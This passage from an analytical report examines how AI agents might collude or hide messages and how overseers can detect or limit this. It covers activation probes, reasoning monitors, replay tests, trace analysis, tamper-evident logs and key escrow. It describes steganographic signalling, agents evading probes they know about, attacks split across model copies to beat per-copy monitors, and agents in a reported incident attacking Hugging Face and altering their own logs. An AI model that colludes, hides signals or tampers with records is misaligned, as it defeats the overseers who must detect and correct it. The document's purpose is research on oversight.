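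Nobody had told the agents to invent expressions or rewarded them for doing so. The Tech Times UK headline nonetheless overstates the results by calling them "secret codes", and Northeastern Global News' *AI agents are developing odd dialects humans struggle to follow* (2026) is closer to the evidence. Andrea Baronchelli, who has spent two decades studying how groups settle on shared words, notes that the experiment did not show agents inventing a whole language or deliberately hiding their conversations. Baronchelli (2026), in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, adds that Emergence ran each world only once, so it is unclear how reliably such expressions appear.

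Baronchelli expects agents to develop some shorthand whenever they meet repeatedly, remember earlier exchanges and need to coordinate, because it saves them from explaining everything again. The agents that attacked Hugging Face gave words such as "HOLD" and "VETO" practical effects on their message board. Such jargon was one reason the investigators needed transcripts to understand the board.

Researchers disagree about where such conventions come from. Quadir's *Groups AI agents spontaneously form own social norms without human help* describes an earlier experiment that Baronchelli worked on, in which groups of language models settled on shared conventions just by interacting. Barrie and Tornberg (*Emergent LLM Behaviors are Observationally Equivalent to Data Leakage*, 2025) object that the models recognised the game and reproduced conventions from their training data. If they are right,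 the experiment shows less about how groups of agents create language. That would be only partly reassuring, because agents trained on similar data could share a convention before exchanging any messages, as the copies of Sol did with the weather sentences. An overseer's own model might also know the convention.

Pressure to be brief can move agents' messages further from English. In *GlossoGen* (2026), agents had to work together on simulated emergencies with a limited budget for messages. When capable models could also discuss each emergency afterwards, they developed new languages with their own grammar. Agents that joined later could learn these languages, and in some cases so could models too weak to invent one.

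Some posts on Moltbook also proposed new languages. *Emergent Languages in Populations of Language Model Agents* (Beltoft, Brach and colleagues, 2026) identified 518 of them, classing 166 as attempts to use less text and 59 as attempts to avoid oversight. The researchers could not tell how far the agents had come up with these ideas themselves, a doubt that is especially serious because people wrote or prompted so many of the site's posts. They found that other language models could learn every one of the languages from its description alone.

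An overseer with a good language model may therefore be able to learn agents' shorthand, if it has enough examples and can see what the agents do in response. Shorthand also looks strange, so the overseer knows that it has not understood something. But strangeness is not a reliable sign of bad intent. Anwar and colleagues show an odd passage from the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model and say that nobody knows whether it is an encoded thought or a harmless quirk. Steganographic messages, by contrast, can look completely normal.

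### What a ban on encryption would achieve

Forbidding encryption would make some kinds of coordination much harder. Any two agents can use standard software to encrypt files of any size, and the recipient will reliably read them correctly. Hidden messages are short and often fail, and agents may need suitable models, a shared secret or many rounds of practice to exchange them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July could not have organised the attack through hidden messages carrying only two bits each.

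Rigging an auction takes far fewer bits, however, and a ban would do little to stop agents that can send them. Blocking encryption software alone would not be enough either. Motwani and colleagues recommend restricting agents to approved outside tools, since a tool can supply abilities that a model lacks. They also consider denying agents access to random numbers, which the more advanced methods require. But honest agents need random numbers for secure joint computation, and Motwani and colleagues prove that a model can in principle produce usable ones by itself. Training models not to hide messages also has limits, because a developer generally cannot train against every possible code without knowing what secrets the agents share.

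A ban on encryption could even make it harder to tell why an agent hid a message. Motwani and colleagues observe that agents that are free to communicate privately have little innocent reason to use steganography, which carries less information. An overseer that discovers it can reasonably suspect an attempt to escape detection. If the marketplace forbade encryption, an agent might hide a message just to keep its principal's customer list from competitors, so finding it would be weaker evidence of collusion.

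The marketplace would also have exposed every honest company's prices and passwords to anyone who could read its traffic. In return, it would get some protection against agents that need to exchange a lot of information or lack the skill to hide it. To detect the others, Anwar and colleagues suggest looking at the agents' actions as well as their text. Colluding agents hide a message so that the receiver will act on it, so the receiver's actions may reveal collusion that is not visible in the text.

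## Detecting coordination without understanding the messages

The argument's fourth premise is that other means of detection are inadequate when overseers cannot read agents' messages. Four kinds of evidence could replace the text: activity inside the models, their written reasoning, how agents react to messages, and outward traces such as bids and timing. Encryption leaves most of this evidence intact because agents have to work with the decrypted text. An overseer's access to the evidence depends on whose agents they are, and its usefulness depends largely on how often a detector raises false alarms.

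### How often an alarm is right

Suppose 1 in every 1,000 interactions in a marketplace is collusive. A detector catches 99% of the collusive interactions and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. Out of 100,000 interactions, 100 are collusive, and the detector catches 99 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 honest ones. The share of its alarms that are right is

99/(99 + 999) ≈ 9%

so about ten out of eleven alarms accuse honest agents. In general, if *b* is the share of interactions that are collusive, *s* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* its false-alarm rate, then

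share of alarms that are right = *bs*/[*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*]

Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise the share of alarms that are right to about 50%, while catching every collusive interaction would barely improve it. Even at the original false-alarm rate, 92% of alarms would be right if an audit of prices had already narrowed the search to a group in which 1 interaction in 10 was collusive. The rate of 1 in 1,000 is an assumption, because nobody knows the true rate for AI agents.

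An overseer can also combine weak evidence. Suppose the odds that two agents are colluding start at 1 to 999, and the overseer makes ten independent observations, each twice as likely when the agents are colluding as when they are honest. Each observation doubles the odds, so after all ten the odds have grown by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and are about even.

Rose and colleagues describe a way to do this while the agents are still talking. The overseer multiplies the likelihood ratios as they come in and raises an alarm once the product reaches 1/α. If the agents are honest, the chance of an alarm is at most α, however long the overseer watches. With α at 0.1%, ten observations of the kind above would set off the alarm. The guarantee holds only if the overseer knows how honest agents behave, and Rose and colleagues have yet to test the method on a large scale.

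### Reading the model instead of its messages

A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, as it generates a response. An activation probe is a simple classifier that takes these numbers as input instead of the model's words. Rose and colleagues built NARCBench, a benchmark for testing whether probes can detect collusion in a group of agents.

The training material consists of 50 committee scenarios from 17 fields, each with four agents and two options. In one, a hospital committee must decide which of two patients receives a liver. The medical evidence favours one patient, but a major donor favours the other. Two members have secret instructions to argue for the donor's choice and can coordinate privately before the public discussion. In the honest version, all four members have ordinary instructions. Rose and colleagues kept only the 36 collusive runs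 in which both colluders clearly coordinated and voted as instructed.

They recorded each agent's activations, *z*, at the end of its public messages, and trained the probe to find the direction *d* that best separated colluders from honest members. An agent's score is

*s* = *z* · *d*

and a higher score means that its activations look more like a colluder's.

The overseer then has to turn four scores into one judgement about the group. The simplest of the five methods takes the highest score. Another, called Deception Split, subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest. Scores of 2.1, 1.7, 0.2 and 0.0 give a highest score of 2.1 and a split of 1.8. Scores of 2.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.0 have the same highest score but a split of 1.1, because only one agent stands out. The other three methods combine the average and spread of the scores, measure how similar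 the agents' activations are, or feed all the activations into another classifier.

Rose and colleagues report the results as AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen collusive run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. A detector that guesses has an AUROC of 0.5, and one that ranks every collusive run above every honest run has an AUROC of 1. Suppose three collusive runs score 9, 7 and 4, and three honest runs score 6, 3 and 2. There are nine ways to pair a collusive run with an honest one, and the collusive run scores higher in eight of them, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

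The probes were trained only on committees, then tested on seven quite different tasks. In a blackjack game, one agent counted cards and told its partner the count through ordinary table talk, using a code they had agreed on privately. The six other tasks included slipping a security flaw past code reviewers and promoting a stock in which two analysts had a hidden stake. The table gives the AUROC of the best method for each model.

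| Model | Card counting | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.99 | 0.72 |

The last model's figure for other tasks covers only three of the six, because it produced no usable collusion in the rest.

The card-counting result is impressive because language models reading the transcripts could not tell collusive games from honest ones unless they had seen examples of this kind of code. When Rose and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet examples from the committees they had trained the probes on, it caught 11 of the 20 collusive games.

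However, the table shows the best of five methods for each model, and an overseer would not know in advance which method would be best. Measuring the similarity of activations worked perfectly on card counting with Qwen, but did no better than guessing on the other tasks. With GPT-OSS, Deception Split had an AUROC of 0.40 on card counting, which is worse than guessing. Collusion was also harder to detect in larger groups. When two of eight Qwen agents colluded, the best AUROC on the other tasks was only 0.64, although card counting remained easy to detect.

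A detector with a high AUROC can also perform poorly as an alarm. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best method caught only 38% of the collusive runs on the other tasks. In the marketplace above, it would raise 38 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so only about 4% of its alarms would be correct. On card counting, one method caught every collusive run at the same false-alarm rate. But the test included only 20 honest games, and a detector that flags none of them could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as 14%.

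Encrypting agents' messages does not interfere with probes, but probes require access to the running model of every agent they monitor. A company that runs its own agents on open-weight models has this access, as does a developer that tests its models before release or serves them to customers. A marketplace normally cannot inspect its suppliers' models. If several suppliers rent the same developer's model, the developer could run probes on all their agents, but it would also need to know which agents were dealing with one another. In a 2026 experiment, Makins and colleagues split an attack among several copies of a model and got past monitors that checked one copy at a time, unless the defender knew which copies belonged together.

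### Does the probe detect collusion or instructions to collude?

In NARCBench, every colluder had instructions to collude and no honest agent did, so a probe could score well just by recognising the instructions. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) tested this by adding agents that received the same instructions and refused to follow them. The study used 2,500 committee discussions and 1,476 code reviews, mostly run with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

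The NARCBench method failed to distinguish the colluders from the refusers (AUROC 0.46). Mohsin and Rahman then trained a probe with refusers among its honest examples, which separated the two groups perfectly. But when they removed the instructions and private messages from the agents' context and measured the activations again, the AUROC fell to 0.61. In repeats with code reviews and two other models, it fell only to between 0.75 and 0.80. All of the probe's training inputs had included the instructions, which may explain part of the drop.

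A detector's score also depends on when it is measured. NARCBench scores a committee after its vote, when a rule that flags any committee in which someone voted for the colluders' option has an AUROC of 0.990. Before the vote, this rule detects nothing. Mohsin and Rahman therefore compared detectors before the vote and counted failed attempts at collusion as well as successful ones. The table shows the share of attempts each detector caught at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

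| Detector | Attempts caught |
|---|---|
| NARCBench method | 6% |
| Best language model reading the public discussion | 25% |
| Probe trained with refusers | 86% |
| Probe trained on agents' own decisions | 45% |

The language model did badly mainly because it had little to read. In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued publicly for the chosen option before the vote. Most of these attempts failed, but an overseer would still want to know about them.

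To train the last probe in the table, Mohsin and Rahman gave agents the instructions to collude and told them they could decide whether to comply. The probe learned to distinguish agents that joined from those that refused. Both groups had the same instructions, so the probe could not use the instructions to tell them apart. It caught fewer attempts, and more training examples did not help. Its worst false alarms came from agents that were coordinating honestly in private, as two suppliers preparing a permitted joint bid might.

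A probe that recognises instructions can still be useful if the overseer cannot see them, for instance because an intruder slipped them into the agent's input. Training can also give a model a collusive goal without any instructions. When Mohsin and Rahman did this, the probe trained with refusers picked out the altered agents with an AUROC of 0.995. But at the threshold they had set on the original task, it also flagged 21% to 28% of the honest groups. An overseer would need to reset the threshold for each new use, which requires many honest examples.

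The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no instructions to collude, and the evidence on detecting collusion in such cases is much weaker. Rose and colleagues tested their probes on pairs of agents that had to check each other's work but, because of a software fault, could not exchange enough information to do it properly. In 229 of 480 rounds, at least one agent approved work it could not have verified. The best of the five detection methods had an AUROC of 0.73, and three did no better than guessing. Rose and colleagues are not sure whether the agents colluded or just judged badly.

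A language model that read the agents' explanations detected written signs of coordination in only two of those 229 rounds. Mohsin and Rahman found the reverse in similar episodes released by another research group. Their probe did no better than guessing, while a classifier that only counted words had an AUROC of 0.89, because those agents discussed their collusion openly. An overseer would therefore benefit from using both kinds of detector.

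Agents may also behave differently if they know about the probe. In one of Mohsin and Rahman's tests, a detector caught 87% of attempts when the agents knew nothing about it, 71% when they knew, and 55% when the colluders also had instructions to evade it. Resetting the threshold recovered much of the loss. None of these agents had trained against the probe, so the results may overstate how well it would detect agents that had.

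### Written reasoning as evidence

Activations reveal that something looks suspicious but not what the agents are planning. A model's written reasoning can reveal both, and encryption between agents does not affect it. Investigators of the Hugging Face incident relied heavily on this reasoning.

But developers can weaken this evidence through training. Rose and colleagues cite two 2025 papers, by Baker and colleagues and by Korbak and colleagues, as showing that monitoring a model's reasoning is fragile under training pressure. For example, a model penalised for writing about collusion might stop writing about it but continue to collude.

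Collusion may be especially easy for an agent to leave out of its written reasoning, because learning whose turn it is to win an order is not a hard problem and the agent may not need to write anything down to solve it. A record that never mentions collusion therefore does little to show that the agent is innocent, though an explicit plan to rig the bidding is strong evidence of guilt.

How much a weaker record matters depends on what the overseer uses it for. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a report for the UK's AI Security Institute based partly on interviews with 25 experts, distinguishes auditing a model before release, monitoring it in use, and investigating an incident afterwards. A monitor has to find rare collusion among a great many honest interactions. An investigator already knows something has gone wrong, so the base-rate problem is much smaller, and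 even a patchy record can show who did what.

The developer of a model can usually read its reasoning in full, and so can a company that runs an open-weight model itself. A company that rents a model sees only the reasoning the developer releases. Competitors and marketplaces normally see none of the reasoning unless the agent's principal hands over the record.

### Testing how a partner reacts

An overseer can also test whether a message carries a hidden code without decoding it. If two agents have agreed on a code, the intended recipient should react to the exact wording of a message, while an outsider should react only to its meaning. Denamganaï turned this idea into a measure called Partner-Outsider Positive Listening.

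The test takes a prompt that the suspected partner received earlier and replays it to a fresh copy of the same model, once with the original message and once with a paraphrase. It then does the same with an outsider, which is another copy that has the public history but not the partner's private instructions or notes. The change in behaviour is the total variation distance between the two sets of replies:

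TV(*p*, *q*) = ½ Σ_a |*p*(*a*) − *q*(*a*)|

Here *p*(*a*) is the share of replies that choose action *a* after the original message, and *q*(*a*) is the share after the paraphrase. If the partner holds its price in 90% of replays with the original and 20% with the paraphrase, and lowers it in the rest, the distance is ½ × (0.7 + 0.7) = 0.7. If the outsider's distance is 0.05, the gap between the two distances is 0.65. Denamganaï also subtracts the variation that appears when the model answers the same prompt repeatedly.

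The experiment used simulated markets with three sellers and three buyers, all built on a DeepSeek model. One seller sent short, scripted remarks about the market. In some markets, the first letter of each remark signaled to a second seller whether to hold its price or lower it. There were ten markets of each kind. The table compares the new measure with a language model that read every seller's messages and judged whether there was collusion in the market.

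| Kind of market | Gap between partner and outsider (95% interval) | Markets flagged by the reader |
|---|---|---|
| No collusion | −0.02 (−0.09 to 0.04) | 9 of 10 |
| Shared bonus, neutral messages | −0.01 (−0.13 to 0.10) | 10 of 10 |
| Shared bonus, intentions stated openly | −0.10 (−0.22 to 0.00) | 10 of 10 |
| Shared bonus and a secret code | 0.59 (0.41 to 0.75) | 6 of 10 |

In a fifth kind of market, the seller used the code and also stated an intention in plain words. The gap was 0.48 when the words agreed with the code and 0.53 when they contradicted it.

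The reader flagged honest markets because their sellers talked openly about minimum prices. It flagged markets with a secret code least often, and it never named the two colluding sellers. The replay test picked out every kind of market with a code, and also shows which agent is acting on the signal.

The method has a narrow scope, though. It did not detect sellers that colluded because of a shared bonus and sent only neutral messages. It also cannot detect a code that depends on what a message means, since a good paraphrase preserves the meaning. All the results come from one model and one simple code, used by agents that did not expect the test. The method is also fairly laborious, since checking 30 of the markets took 7,360 replayed replies, or about 245 per market.

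The overseer needs the partner's logged prompts and a copy of its model, but not the model's activations. Encryption in transit doesn't prevent the test as long as the log contains the decrypted messages. A buying company could therefore test its own purchasing agent for signals from a favoured supplier. A marketplace could not test two sales agents unless at least one of the suppliers cooperated.

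Anwar and colleagues offer a related measure, which they call the steganographic gap. The auditor picks a task and compares how much a message helps two readers with it:

gap = usable information for a reader that knows the code − usable information for a reader that doesn't

"Usable" matters because a well-hidden message contains the same information for everyone, but only a reader with the right knowledge can extract it. If a message lets an informed reader identify one of four equally likely options, while an uninformed reader can only guess, the gap is two bits. The comparison doesn't need a collection of ordinary text, but it does need an informed reader and a guess about what the message is for. Denamganaï points out that the gap can be positive even when no agent acts on the hidden information. Openly encrypted messages would also produce a large gap, so the measure cannot distinguish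 a code from ordinary confidentiality.

If the agents are supposed to share a goal, an overseer can look at their results instead of their messages. *Colosseum* gives a team of agents an explicit joint objective and measures regret, which is how far their actions fall short of the best they could have done together. If a team of delivery agents could complete 100 deliveries but completes 80 because two of them keep the easy routes for each other, its regret is 20. In audits of pricing algorithms, regret instead means the profit a single seller missed.

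Incompetent agents also produce regret, so *Colosseum* adds a language model that judges the agents' communication. The audit also tested checking the messages in the agents' secret channel and verifying their claims to stop misinformation from spreading. Both countermeasures significantly reduced collusion. Checking messages requires that they be readable, but verifying a claim requires only a reliable source for the facts. Neither countermeasure carries over easily to a marketplace, where a buyer and its suppliers have no single objective to measure them against.

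### When only traces remain

An overseer that cannot inspect agents' models can still see what the agents do in public. Ghanem (2026) designed a detector for this situation in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*. In one proposed test, suppliers' agents submit sealed bids on a procurement platform, and some secretly arrange who will win each round. The platform's operator sees messages, tool use and timing, perhaps only for some of the agents.

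The detector combines five signals: a statistical link between what agents write and who wins, results that depend on the agents' identities in a way chance would not explain, unusual wording, unusual timing and unusual tool use. End-to-end encryption would hide the wording from the operator but leave the timing of messages, the bids and the winners visible.

Sometimes the winners are enough to raise suspicion. Suppose four equally competitive suppliers bid for 12 orders, and each is equally likely to win every time. The chance that they win in strict rotation throughout is

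24/4¹² ≈ 1/700,000

because there are 24 possible orders of rotation. But there could be an innocent explanation. A supplier that has just won may be too busy to bid low for the next order, or the buyer may spread its orders on purpose.

Ghanem's design is still a proposal. Ghanem labels every number in the paper's results tables as an illustrative placeholder, so there is no evidence yet of how well the detector works.

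The paper's theoretical limit does not depend on those figures. Let ε be the relative entropy between the traces of honest and colluding agents, measured in natural units instead of bits. If a detector has a false-alarm rate of α, the share of collusion it catches is at most

α + √(ε/2)

With α at 1% and ε at 0.005, no detector can catch more than 6% of the collusion from those traces. An overseer that sees only a quarter of the colluders' messages could catch at most 3.5%, assuming, as the paper does, that the evidence from separate messages adds up. Longer observation can raise ε, so the limit leaves overseers a reasonable chance of catching agents that communicate a lot, but a poor chance of catching those that send very little.

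*Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues, 2026) shows that even observing unlimited messages may not be enough to detect a hidden signal. The paper considers an assistant that can read a user's private records and sends routine requests to another company's agent. Suppose an honest assistant ends half its messages with "Thanks" and half with "Regards", at random, while a dishonest one writes "Thanks" if the user has a certain illness and "Regards" otherwise. If half the users have the illness, both assistants use each phrase equally often. An auditor who knows the exact frequencies still cannot tell them apart, although the dishonest assistant reveals a full bit of private information in every message. To detect the signal, the auditor would have to match each message with the record behind it.

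A further test used a small Qwen model that read incident reports and told another agent which of 16 routes each report should take. The reports also contained an unrelated private fact, which a dishonest version of the sender leaked by choosing which of its ordinary replies to send. The receiver could recover the fact in all 8,192 test rounds, while routing accuracy was only slightly lower, at 98.6% instead of 98.9%. General-purpose monitors did no better than guessing. A monitor that knew the sender's rule had an AUROC of 0.645 with one message and 0.972 with 16. Against another sender, designed to leave the overall pattern of messages unchanged, the same monitor had an AUROC of only 0.54.

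Pandey and colleagues had more success with prevention. They replaced each message with a standard statement of the route, so the receiver made the same decisions without seeing the sender's wording. They prove that if the private fact is equally likely to be true or false for every route, the remaining leak, in bits, is at most twice the error rate. Their error rate was 1.4%, so the limit is 0.028 bits, even if the agents share a secret key.

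Standardising messages works well when the receiver needs only one of a few fixed answers. In a negotiation, a standard form has the same limit as a paraphrase, because it has to preserve the agents' legitimate choices. Whoever standardises the messages has to read them. If the agents use end-to-end encryption, the sender's own software has to standardise them, and a marketplace would need some assurance that it does.

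### What each overseer is left with

The table sets out what access each kind of evidence requires and how much of it end-to-end encryption takes away.

| Evidence | Access the overseer needs | Effect of encryption |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | every agent's running model | none |
| Written reasoning | the agents' full records | none |
| Reactions to reworded messages | the recipient's logged prompts and a copy of its model | none, if the log holds decrypted messages |
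| Shortfall from a shared goal | the agents' actions and a clear joint objective | none |
| Outward traces | bids, results, timing and any readable messages | removes the wording |

A single company that runs all the agents can collect every kind of evidence in this table, so in its case the fourth premise is weak as a claim about encryption. OpenAI could have read the reasoning of the agents that attacked Hugging Face even if they had encrypted their message board, but it had not switched on the monitors. The company's main difficulty is that detectors make mistakes, and they would do so even if the messages were readable. It can reduce these errors by checking the agent's reasoning or running a replay test after a probe raises an alarm. If two detectors each had the 99% and 1% rates of the first example and made their mistakes independently, 91% of the interactions that both flagged would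 be collusive. Two probes that respond to the same instructions would not be independent, so the checks should rely on different kinds of evidence.

The premise is stronger when the agents have different principals. The marketplace operator cannot inspect the suppliers' models or reasoning, and suppliers that profit from collusion have little reason to inspect them. Encryption also hides the wording of the messages, one of the few things the operator could otherwise see. The wording was poor evidence of collusion in Denamganaï's markets, where the reader flagged nearly every honest market, but it would reveal sales agents that openly agreed to fix prices. Without the wording, the operator might still notice a rotation of winners or a burst of messages before each price rise. Because honest suppliers far outnumber dishonest ones, such a pattern would rarely justify a penalty, but it could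 justify asking the suppliers for their agents' logs.

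## Keeping overseers' access without abolishing confidentiality

A marketplace operator that suspects its suppliers of rigging bids can ask for their agents' logs, but the suppliers may have kept none, and the operator may have no power to insist. The argument's fifth premise is that overseers should preserve some ability to monitor. Designs that preserve it differ widely in what they expose and to whom. A simple one, in Motwani and colleagues' model, lets agents encrypt their messages as long as a monitor can decrypt them.

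### Who holds the keys when agents serve rivals

The monitor in this model is a single party, human, software or both, that watches every channel. A passive monitor only reads messages, while an active one can also insert its own, and the most powerful version can alter the agents' internal states. A company that runs all the agents can easily act as the monitor by keeping a copy of their keys.

Nobody fills this role in the server marketplace. Anyone who could decrypt every message would know the buyer's spending ceiling and each supplier's costs. If the marketplace operator had that power and earned a commission on each sale, it would gain from high prices and know how far it could push them. A competition authority would not gain from high prices, but it would hold the commercial secrets of every honest company in the market. If the monitor could also insert messages, a supplier could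 disown an awkward offer by claiming the monitor had sent it.

The condition is easier to meet if different parties monitor different messages. Each principal can read its own agent's conversations, which is enough to protect a buyer whose agent accepts an inflated price from a favoured supplier. It is not enough when two suppliers' sales agents divide up the orders, because the suppliers that can read those messages profit from the collusion. Someone outside the pair of agents can decrypt the messages in both cases, so to distinguish them, the condition as Motwani and colleagues word it would also have to require that the monitor does not benefit from the collusion.

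### Logs at each end

In the least intrusive design, each principal logs its own agent's messages before encryption and after decryption, so the marketplace, the cloud provider and rival suppliers learn nothing new.

The log has to be out of the agent's reach, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to alter the records of their actions. *Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (Budzyn, Brodzik and Szczepkowski, 2026), a design from the telecoms company Orange, points to AgentSight, a tool that runs in the core of the computer's operating system. It captures the encrypted traffic between an agent and its language model, recovers the text, and links it to what happens next on the machine, such as which programs start. Someone monitoring only the programs could not tell whether the user's request, a malicious instruction or the model's own mistake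 had started them.

Logging takes up storage and weakens security somewhat. A log undoes the benefit of forward secrecy because it keeps the text of old messages. If a supplier keeps six months of logs, someone who steals them could read six months of negotiations. The supplier can reduce this risk by encrypting the logs with a key that it keeps offline.

A supplier could also edit its own logs before handing them over. The marketplace can make this detectable by requiring a running fingerprint. For each message *m*_i, the logging software picks a random number *r*_i and uses a hash function *H* to compute

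*h*_i = *H*(*h*_{i−1}, *m*_i, *r*_i)

The supplier sends the latest *h* to the marketplace operator every evening. The random numbers prevent the operator from checking guesses at short messages against *h*, so the operator learns nothing about the text. If the supplier later changes or deletes an entry, the log will no longer match the fingerprint the operator has.

The fingerprint does not reveal messages that the supplier never logged. If the other party is honest, its log will fill the gap, and signatures make that log much more convincing. Avizheh and colleagues describe a malicious agent that asks an innocent one to do a step that is secretly part of writing an attack program. Their system, MAGIQ, makes each message attributable to its sender, so the innocent agent can prove who made the request. Two colluding suppliers can agree to log nothing, but each may secretly keep the other's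 signed messages, which would be strong evidence to offer an authority in return for immunity.

Suppliers that profit from collusion are unlikely to do any of this unless someone can oblige them to keep the logs and produce them.

### What the law requires companies to keep

The European Union's AI Act contains such an obligation, but as of December 2026 it does not yet apply. Its central duty is that high-risk AI systems must be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. The companies that provide these systems must also keep the logs under their control for at least six months, according to the text in Mishcon's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. Companies that use the systems have a similar duty. According to datenschutz-notizen, a German data-protection blog, providers must also give the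 authorities access to the logs during an inquiry.

In July 2026, the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems through the Digital Omnibus on AI, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026). The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), dates its publication to 24 July and its entry into force to three days later. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, which the Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, gives the new dates:

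| Kind of high-risk system | Logging duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

Europe's standards bodies contributed to the delay by missing two deadlines for the technical standards that companies are supposed to follow. They published the first, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus only postponed those demands. Proposals to extend logging to more kinds of agents would meet the same objection.

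Most purchasing agents will probably remain outside these duties after 2027. The high-risk uses on the European Commission's *AI Act* page include safety components in critical infrastructure, exam scoring, software that sorts job applications, and credit scoring for loans. That list could well cover an agent that assesses borrowers, but it does not obviously cover one that buys servers.

The duties are also poorly suited to detecting cartels. The Act requires a record of events detailed enough for the system's purpose, which need not include the full text of every message. A log might show that a sales agent contacted a competitor at 10:14 without showing what it said. Six months is also short compared with the 28 years that the organic peroxides cartel lasted. A marketplace operator could require more in its terms of participation, such as keeping complete messages for five years, but agents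 that meet on the open internet have no operator to set such terms.

### Records that an outside body can open

A supplier could still defeat an investigation by refusing to hand over its logs or by destroying them. To prevent this, the agents' software could seal a second copy of each message for an independent body, which would be allowed to open the copies only under set conditions, such as a court order.

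Several institutions can share the key so that none can open the records alone. Suppose the key is 42, and calculations are modulo 101, meaning that only the remainder after division by 101 counts. The software picks a random slope, say 17, and draws the line

*y* = 42 + 17*x*

It gives the marketplace operator the value at *x* = 1 (59), an auditor the value at *x* = 2 (76), and a court the value at *x* = 3 (93). Any two of them can combine their values to reconstruct the line and read the key at *x* = 0. Anyone holding only one value learns nothing about the key, because every possible key fits that value with some slope. Real keys are far longer, but the method is the same.

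Governments have sought similar access to people's communications for decades. Under the US government's Clipper proposal in the 1990s, a trusted third party would have held copies of decryption keys and released them to police who had proper legal authority. Internet companies resisted, and the government eventually gave up. When American and British officials revived the idea of built-in access, 15 computer scientists and security experts argued against it in *Keys Under Doormats* (Neumann, 2015).

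"Keys Under Doormats" raises three technical objections to built-in police access. First, it would reverse the practice of deleting keys immediately after use, so one theft could expose years of messages. Second, it would make systems more complicated, and each new feature can interact with others to create security flaws. Hundreds of thousands of developers would have to add and test it, and testing would be hard because the police normally use such access in secret. Third, the keys would be a concentrated target, since anyone who stole them could read everything. Engineers usually protect very valuable keys by storing them offline or splitting them, but the police wanted access too quickly for either method.

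The danger was real. Chinese hackers had broken into Google's database of surveillance targets, presumably to find out which Chinese agents the Americans were watching. Many US government agencies had lost sensitive data because they all relied on one poorly protected personnel office.

Neumann and co-authors thought jurisdiction might be the greatest obstacle. If a British company's messaging app had users in China, would the company have to give the Chinese police access? Someone would have to decide which countries respected the rule of law enough to take part. The group also doubted that the police needed access. In 1992, an FBI unit had warned that within three years no more than 40% of wiretaps would be intelligible, yet the police ended up with better surveillance than before.

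They did not object to lawful surveillance as such, and asked anyone proposing new rules to first publish concrete technical requirements so that others could look for flaws. No comparable requirements exist for AI agents in general, so we can only ask which of the objections would still apply.

### Which objections carry over to agents

Storing many keys in one place is at least as serious a problem with agents. Their messages can contain prices, customer records and working passwords, as the leak from Moltbook showed. A store of keys to a whole market's negotiations would be valuable to competitors as well as criminals. Jurisdiction is no easier, because a German buyer may deal with a Chinese supplier through an American marketplace, and each government could claim access.

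The objection about speed is weaker. Cartel investigations can take years, so a court and an auditor have time to fetch their shares of a key from offline storage. An overseer trying to stop an attack in progress cannot wait for them to do that, but in July 2026 OpenAI owned the agents and needed nobody's permission to read their messages.

A marketplace also has less need to keep its method of access secret. It can announce that it seals copies of messages, publish the software, and invite suppliers to test it. It can limit the added complexity by requiring everyone to use the same well-examined program. A law covering every agent on the internet would lack this advantage, because many developers would have to build the access into different products.

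The biggest difference is that agents leave other evidence. When two people talk over an encrypted line, there may be no readable copy outside their own devices, and the police cannot inspect their thoughts. An agent's principal can record its instructions, messages and written reasoning, and an authority can demand those records without holding any special key. The principal might destroy them, but a duty to preserve logs, backed by daily fingerprints and penalties for gaps, would address this at much less risk than a key that opens everyone's messages.

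The strength of the claim to privacy depends on whom the agent represents. A sales agent's messages are mostly about a company's business, and competition authorities can already search companies' files when they have grounds for suspicion. A personal agent might write to its owner's doctor about test results or to a lawyer about a divorce. Someone who delegates such a message has as strong a claim to confidentiality as someone who types it. If governments could open agents' messages but not people's, people would lose privacy as they delegated more of their correspondence. The case against built-in access to people's messages therefore applies almost unchanged to personal agents.

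Sealed copies would also miss some collusion. An agent could encrypt a message before putting it into the monitored channel, and investigators who opened the record would find a second layer of encryption they couldn't read. This would be good evidence that the agent had broken a rule, but it would not reveal what the agents had agreed. Hidden signals and tacit coordination would still go undetected.

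### Mediators that need not read the messages

An overseer can also limit what messages can carry, instead of preserving a copy for later. Cryptographers began working on this because their own protocols had given dishonest senders a way to hide signals. Secure encryption relies on random numbers, so the same bid has many valid encrypted forms, and a sender can signal by choosing among them without any outsider being able to detect it. A marketplace that encrypts bids to protect its suppliers could therefore give them a hidden channel that plain bids lacked.

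Lepinski, Micali and shelat (2005), in *Collusion-Free Protocols*, proved that a protocol can sometimes prevent such signals even though nobody can detect them. They compare a real protocol with an ideal card game in which each player sits in a signal-blocking cage and can communicate only with a trusted dealer. Even in the ideal game, a player can inform an accomplice through its moves, for instance by raising a bet. A protocol is collusion-free if it gives dishonest players no way to communicate during the game beyond what the ideal game allows.

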